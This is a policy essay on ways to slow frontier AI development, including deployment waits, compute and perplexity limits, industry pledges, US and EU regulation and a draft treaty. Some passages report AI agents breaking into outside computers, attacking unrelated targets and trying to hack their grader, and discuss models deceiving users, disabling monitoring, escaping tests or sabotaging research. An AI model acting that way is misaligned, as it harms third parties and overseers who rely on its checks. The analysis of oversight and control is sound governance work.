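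The length of the wait is easy to specify, but the rule also has to define which models are new. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could release a series of small improvements, each too minor to count. Lifland's estimates rest on the generous assumption that every improvement has to wait. Regulators may struggle to draw the line because the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A company might also get around the rule by letting an outside firm do research with the new model and then buying the results, or by using a rival's model. One sign of cheating would be a jump in the pace of research within days of a new model finishing its training.

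In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) rate research caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. They think a long waiting period would also delay the point when AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. A freeze is an alternative to a waiting period, and bars any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research, however old the model is.

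Delaying the training of a model does much less than delaying its use in research. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, postponing a pretraining run for six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This looks like a mistake, but the researchers don't stop working when the training run does. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve by about 23% in six weeks, so the late run produces a better model than a punctual one would have. The company's main loss is six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6% faster than the old one, 42 days without it would put the company back by about two and a half days. (Lifland thinks the real delay would be slightly longer than the model suggests.)

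| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Continues throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
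| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The figures for the waits and the postponed run are medians of very wide distributions, and all come from one group, which changed its forecasts sharply after a single report. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact delays, because it follows from how much of the research each measure leaves untouched.

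Lifland uses the term software overhang for the improvements that pile up while a company can't use them in a large training run. They may produce a sudden jump when training resumes, and in the meantime somebody may steal them. gw thinks OpenAI released a backlog of such improvements in a March 2026 model, which would be an accidental example. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model in similar terms.

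### The dispute over perplexity

Limits on inputs all have the problem that the same inputs produce more capable models each year. In November Pachocki proposed limiting a result instead. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, so perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then 2.1. Each limit would hold until developers' ability to monitor their models had caught up.

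Pachocki believes that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and other techniques mostly harness it. On that view, perplexity measures the source of future abilities, including those nobody has thought to test for. Tests of particular skills soon become useless because models get nearly everything right, whereas loss has provided one continuous scale since GPT-3.5. According to KIberblick, Pachocki expects further abilities that will change the field when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The argument for a limit there is that people should be prepared before those abilities appear. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who also called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

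Kaplan's reply on 4 December welcomed the disclosure and raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
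| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored well below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well and scored 130, 133 and 140. These figures count against the idea that later training merely harnesses what pretraining created, at least if harnessing means adding little.

Kaplan also objects that a company could change its score without changing what its models can do, by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct answers zero probability. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so an inspector can compare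 how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can find ways of earning them that its designers never intended. Lorica reports that Anthropic also points out that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, which would create a software overhang.

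Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, separating the effect of perplexity from that of release date. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. A perplexity limit would therefore slow progress to about 52% of its previous rate, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%, so two years of progress would take just under four. The true slowdown could well be smaller, because developers under a limit would move effort from pretraining to other work. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

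Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears, since both could accept loss as one warning among several. Pachocki proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements", and concedes that perplexity doesn't capture step-by-step reasoning and has no direct link to particular tasks. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and has published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan is more convincing on whether loss should be the main limit, because the last two years produced the kind of progress that such a limit would have missed. But a developer has to build a model before anyone can test its capabilities, whereas developers can forecast loss before a large run. Forecast loss could therefore determine which runs need advance approval, and tests of the finished model could determine what its owner may do with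 it. It would be easy to see if the limit was failing, because capability scores would keep rising while loss stayed just above it.

### Permission that depends on evidence of safety

Every measure so far restricts progress whether or not a particular model is dangerous. A regulator could instead let a developer proceed only when it shows that the risk is low enough. Lifland and colleagues consider this the long-run ideal. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum. A company would then have a reason to adopt an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but much safer, which a compute cap doesn't encourage. Developers with good evidence that their risk is low could continue, and society would get the benefits of their models sooner.

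Nobody knows how to measure the risk. Lifland and colleagues give a limit of 1% existential risk per month as an example, but a developer that stayed exactly at that limit for a year would run an 11% risk of catastrophe. A limit of 0.1% a month comes to about 1.2% a year, but assessors would have to tell 0.1% from 1% for a kind of event that has never happened. Competent people could disagree about the same model by more than a factor of ten. A company would look for a lenient assessor, and a government could use the uncertainty to favour its friends or punish its critics. For these reasons Lifland opposes relying on this approach now, though he thinks governments should have the power to block a dangerous model.

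The system also needs one of the other brakes. When a developer fails the assessment, somebody has to make sure it stops, which means checking what its chips are doing.

A year without a catastrophe would be poor evidence that the assessments were working, since a year with a 5% risk of catastrophe would usually pass without one too. Smaller failures would be more informative. Assessors could predict how often a model will deceive its users, disable monitoring or break out of a test environment, and then compare the predictions with what happens. If approved models kept doing things that the assessors had called very unlikely, the regulator would have reason to distrust their estimates of catastrophic risk too. Comparing independent assessments of the same model would also show how much the results depended on who made them.

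### Using the time, and releasing the brake

The AI Futures Project doesn't think its own measures would gain enough time. Larsen and Dean say the year gained from a research cap would most likely not prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more lasting arrangement. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI reliably do what people want, so making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei is more hopeful about what a year or two could achieve. If Lifland is right, a short delay would be useful mainly for preparing a longer one.

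Improving security is an urgent use of the time, and it doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. Parrack argues that leading developers are not on course to protect their models and methods from a determined state, so a rival could steal them and catch up overnight. If that happened, a slowdown in one country would achieve little, because the thief could continue from the same point.

The time also has to go into safety research, which won't happen automatically when capabilities research slows. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of it early on, lowers the risk to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best of Gan's rules that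 also slowed capabilities research improved on this by less than one percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research works, which nobody knows. The model also limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it can't show the effect of a ten-year slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers. Gan's results suggest that sending more of it to safety research, and doing so early, might reduce the risk more.

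People should write down the condition for lifting a restriction before they impose it. Otherwise a company will be tempted to decide that it is ready when its money runs low or a rival catches up. Pachocki's example of such a condition is a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Aguirre sets a much higher bar for highly autonomous, general and superhuman AI. He would wait until the scientific understanding and institutions exist to build it safely, then leave the decision to humanity as a whole.

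A milestone is only useful if a developer can fail it. An outside team could test a monitoring method by training hidden faults into some models, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research, and seeing whether the developer finds them. Even if the developer found all of 30 planted faults, at the usual 95% level of confidence the method might still miss nearly a tenth of such faults. To show that it missed fewer than 1%, the developer would have to find about 300 in a row. Even that would not be conclusive, because planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves in training.

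Passing the test would justify a small increase in capability, followed by another test on the new model. Lifting the restrictions all at once would be risky, especially if research had continued. If algorithms improved sixfold a year during a two-year stop on training runs, the first new run would have 36 times the effective compute of the last one, even on the same chips. The developer would have tested its safety methods only on much weaker models.

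## Steering by AI companies and national governments

Somebody has to apply a brake on AI, check that developers obey it and decide when to release it. A good candidate for that job would pass four tests:

1. Power: it can slow the whole frontier, including developers who would rather not slow down.
2. Motive: it will want to slow growth even when doing so is expensive for it.
3. Legitimacy: the people who live with its decisions have some say in them, or have accepted the procedure that produced them.
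4. Correction: if it slows growth too little, too much or in the wrong place, someone can find out and make it change course.

Passing one test doesn't make up for failing another. A company that sincerely wants to slow AI will achieve little if it can't affect its rivals, and a powerful steerer that nobody can correct may be worse than having no steerer at all.

### From a pause to pacing

A frontier developer can change its own plans in a day, without waiting for a law. But if the leading company stops, it delays the frontier only until the second-place company catches up, so a company with a three-month lead can delay it by three months at most. For a longer delay, companies have to slow down together, either by choice or because someone makes them.

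In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which was then about a week old. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

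No leading developer announced a pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI could have paused for a while without giving up anything. By the following spring, Google and Anthropic had models that matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which required a dangerous model.

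Those tools were still missing three years later, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Published in July, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Its supporters are much better placed than those of the 2023 letter, since most of that letter's famous signatories were outside the leading laboratories. But it asks for much less than the letter did, because it requests only the ability to slow down and does not say when anyone should use it.

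The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If each competitor would slow down provided the others did, knowing that rivals are worried too makes restraint easier. But not all signatories control their companies' budgets, and a rival can't tell from a signature what a company will do when it has the chance to build a better model.

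### The proposals of Amodei, Altman and Brockman

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

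He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the developer kept its safety promises and would report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

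*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five principles. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

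Anthropic adopted part of this plan without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will keep each new frontier model out of AI research for 14 days, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. The company says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

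In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 but ought to stop. The passage he quotes does describe the wait as an experiment and a "first small step". A short trial can show whether staff follow the rule and whether evaluators can check it, but it shows much less about whether Anthropic would accept a wait long enough to lose customers.

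Amodei hopes good practices will spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. This probably works for practices that burden a company less than losing a good engineer would, but it is less likely to work for a long delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic can lead this race only by staying near the front of the race to build more capable AI, so it also pushes its rivals towards superintelligence.

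On the day Anthropic announced its wait, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Like Pachocki, they wanted developers to agree on the limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The suggested yardstick was Pachocki's measure, perplexity. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

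Both companies had already accepted in 2023 that they might sometimes need to slow AI development for safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, and OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast the most capable AI improved each year. The proposals have since become more specific, but they still require very little of companies, as the table shows.

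| Proposal | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the largest models | Nothing |
| Employee statement, July 2026 | American support for tools to slow AI research | Nothing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators, then limits agreed among companies, then among countries | Anthropic promised to admit evaluators |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A law with five principles | Anthropic promised a 14-day wait and a later training run |
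| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Limits that rise as safeguards improve | Nothing until developers agree on the limits |

When a company breaks a promise, regulators may accuse it of deceiving its customers, and shareholders may sue it for misleading them. But the company can usually avoid both by announcing that its policy has changed.

The people making these promises also have strong reasons to weaken them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would postpone its share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay spares OpenAI some pressure from the stock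 market, but private investors also expect a return.

### Can companies judge their own risks?

In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, a reason that weakens as the models improve. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training methods.

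METR was more critical of the reasoning than of the conclusion. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a company's assessment concludes "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A conclusion of "low" is then little reassurance, because it reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 20% to 16%.

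METR also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports Amodei's case for evaluators with inside access. It also weakens any claim that companies can be left to judge their own risks, since Anthropic publishes more about its risks than the law requires and still fell well short of what METR wanted.

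Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, thinks embedded evaluators will not solve the problem. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors work alongside bank staff, but banks accept this because the law requires it and the fines are severe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who will pay evaluators at a company where he sees even entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators are not independent if the AI industry's backers pay them as well as employees, and that if they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned large fees from the company and approved its misleading accounts.

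METR's October review is some evidence against this comparison, because Arthur Andersen did not publish criticism of Enron's accounts while it was approving them. But Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A critical review doesn't change that, but a law could guarantee evaluators access, pay them from a levy on all developers, let a regulator assign them, and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

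More broadly, Karpf accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself in ways that suit Anthropic. This is partly unfair, since even the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. In June Amodei had already proposed compulsory testing for dangers including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But Karpf is right that, until a law passes, Anthropic chooses how long it waits, who inspects it and what the public learns.

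### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Even if every developer wanted a joint slowdown, competition law might forbid it. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products looks like one. Acting for the sake of safety may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful, and that they should take that argument to Congress.

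European law has treated slower innovation as harm to customers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safer technology, AI companies would be holding back a more dangerous one, but a court would still want to know who had decided that customers should wait.

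Competition law is a smaller obstacle to a joint slowdown than it appears. Each company can legally slow down by itself and announce it. Competitors can jointly ask for a law, and agreements to share safety tests are much easier to defend than agreements on when to release a model. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can also sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which gives participants a defence against competition claims. A joint slowdown is therefore possible, but the strongest forms need a government's approval, as Amodei acknowledges.

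### What the United States has done

A government can force AI companies to slow down. The United States could do so more effectively than any other country because the leading developers are American. Congress could require audits, limit compute, impose waiting periods or give an agency the power to block a training run. Without a new law, the president has to use powers Congress granted for other purposes.

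President Trump's administration first chose a voluntary approach. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an early draft would have required 90 days of testing before a company released a powerful model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed on 2 June invites companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners.

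Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a general release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could regard such requests as voluntary. The think tank is a frequent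 critic of Trump, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of the request.

This episode is the clearest evidence so far that a government can hold back a frontier model. Doing so took only a few days and required no new law. Anthropic has since put newer versions of Fable on sale, so the government's action was a delay rather than a ban.

The government did much worse on legitimacy and correction. It completed its framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration was also in court with Anthropic over a military contract, and warns that a president could use secret approvals to reward friends and punish critics. Without published rules, nobody can tell whether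 a decision was made for safety or out of a grudge. The Center accepts that presidents may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review.

### The Accord and the president's changing mind

Trump's public statements changed several times in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he met the heads of the largest AI companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

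The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to try to stop their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The Accord has no penalty for a company that fails to meet its commitments, and it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it lets companies decide how much oversight they face. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

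On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had already ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The force can coordinate agencies and advise on the use of their existing powers, but a president can't create new legal duties for companies by setting up a task force.

According to Reuters, Trump told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A developer deciding whether to hold back would struggle to predict from these remarks what government rules its rivals will face in six months, even though the remarks can be read as a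 consistent preference for light controls.

The US government has reasons both to slow AI development and to promote it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But Trump regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and the industry makes large political donations. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. Voters can also say they favour slowing AI without giving anything up, and their support might fall if slower development meant fewer jobs or more expensive services.

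### Whether a court could stop development

A lawsuit is the only way to seek a halt without persuading a company or a president. The first difficulty is that an American court will hear a case only if the plaintiff can show a real and imminent injury. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. The appeals court held in 2010 that speculative fear of future harm was not enough. Someone suing over extinction by AI would have better evidence, including warnings from the AI companies themselves, but would still have to convince a judge that the harm was more than speculative.

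Courts have been more willing to halt a technology when an official skipped a legally required step. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the University of California from releasing genetically altered bacteria in a field, because the National Institutes of Health had approved the test without properly assessing its environmental effects. The researchers carried out the test in 1987. Training an AI model requires no comparable federal approval, so opponents have no decision to challenge. A licensing law would therefore let the government refuse a licence and give citizens a way to contest one.

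### A law with penalties in Europe

The European Union already has binding powers over frontier models. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

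The European law does better than the American arrangements on legitimacy and correction. An elected parliament and the member states' governments passed it, anyone can read it, and a company that thinks the Commission is wrong can go to court. But the law has limited power, because most of the leading models come from the United States, and a developer there could refuse to comply, stop selling in Europe and continue its work at home. The Commission could not stop a training run in Texas, although the prospect of losing a large market gives developers a real reason to follow the law.

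The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. The American order has a similar gap, since it concerns access before a model's release. An intelligence explosion could happen almost entirely inside a company, with models that it used for research and never sold. Inspecting a model at release can help protect customers, but by then its developer may have been using it for months to build the next one. The speed limit in Amodei's outline and the controls on research compute that Lifland and his colleagues propose would apply to that earlier stage, but no government has yet imposed either.

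### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Karpf makes much the same accusation from the opposite political side. He thinks Anthropic wants the government to require tests that the company already runs.

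Regulation risks favouring established AI companies. If an annual audit cost $20 million, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 10% of the revenue of one earning $200 million. A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve the current ranking, which would benefit the leader. Officials would also depend on established companies for advice, because those companies know more than any regulator about how the technology works.

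Some details of Amodei's plan would be strange choices for a company trying to capture its regulator. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits when they carelessly cause harm. A company seeking protection would normally ask for one weak national rule and immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does say that Congress could override state laws on the same safety functions if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. That could be a concession to rivals or an advantage for Anthropic, depending on who wrote the final text.

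Exempting small developers would solve much of the cost problem. A waiting period only for frontier models would also fall mainly on the leading companies, which could not use their best model for research during that time. Sacks's objection also applies to the approach he prefers, because companies largely choose how they are overseen under the Accord. A rule can also be good even if its supporters benefit from it. DuPont expected to make money from substitutes for CFCs, but limiting CFCs has still helped the ozone layer recover.

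### The fear of losing the lead

Many American officials would accept the case for slowing AI if they did not think China would overtake them. The limit on what a leading company can achieve alone also applies to a leading country. If the United States were eight months ahead, it could stop for eight months or work at half speed for sixteen before China drew level, which is eight months of delay either way. This assumes that China would continue at its own speed. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because they would slow down too, and shorter if they stole the models.

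Amodei thinks the lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He would also try to extend it by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills before Congress that he supports for this purpose. If a year or two is enough to make AI much safer, a slowdown confined to the United States might achieve most of what is needed.

Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, replies that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the remaining lead allowed. This plan risks using up the lead during negotiations. If talks took six months of an eight-month lead and then failed, the United States would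 have two months left to slow down alone.

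## Steering by treaty, world authority or machine

A country that slows AI development alone gains only as much time as its nearest rival needs to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would gain about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

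Restraint by one country also gets harder to maintain. As the country's lead shrinks, waiting becomes riskier, and voters see little sign of the danger the slowdown may be preventing. Researchers and investors can move abroad, and a new government can cancel the policy.

An agreement between states to slow growth would leave fewer rivals outside it. A world authority would go further, because no state could defy it. A machine guardian would take the decision away from people.

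### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligent AI for about twenty years. Their draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI for purposes such as medicine. Progress towards superintelligence would stop for as long as necessary, possibly for decades.

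The limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could operate without monitoring.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
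| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned, with exceptions for uses judged safe | More than two years |

The ban has a low threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted amount of computation in training, and European law presumes a systemic risk only above $10^{25}$ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Developers could try to get round the limit by training an older model further, so the draft allows only $10^{23}$ operations of further training for models that predate the agreement.

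To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Intelligence agencies can already find the largest data centres from their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

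New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, giving them a reason to join.

Inspectors would also check how people used the declared chips. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could require slower connections between chips. Training sends far more data between chips than answering users' questions does, so slow connections would make it hard to train new models in a data centre but still allow existing ones to run. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

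The most controversial part of the draft is its ban on research into better training methods for general AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues think that banning research is normally a bad idea but that the other limits would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, $10^{22}$ operations would achieve what takes $10^{24}$ today. Anyone with 16 chips could then do in a week, legally and without inspection, what the treaty was meant to prevent. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, that point would arrive in about two and a half years. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong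 and perhaps impossible.

Enforcing a research ban means monitoring people as well as machines. By one estimate, the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and join organisations that might be hiding forbidden projects. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. The ban would also seriously restrict researchers who had done nothing wrong, because they would lose the right to teach or publish forbidden work.

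### Enforcing the treaty, and ending it

A government that suspected another of hiding a project could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's executive council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Penalties for cheating would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

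A threat to bomb data centres might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war. An agreement between the two would therefore depend mainly on each wanting it to continue.

The draft also has a gap in its inspections. At first only the United States and China would sit on the executive council, and both would have to approve each challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, though no government had requested one by 2025. Both powers would continue to use satellites and spies, but each would have to decide whether a refused inspection was proof of cheating.

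The same two governments could amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think this arrangement reflects who has power over AI and allows quick decisions. Still, billions of people would live under rules their governments could not vote to change.

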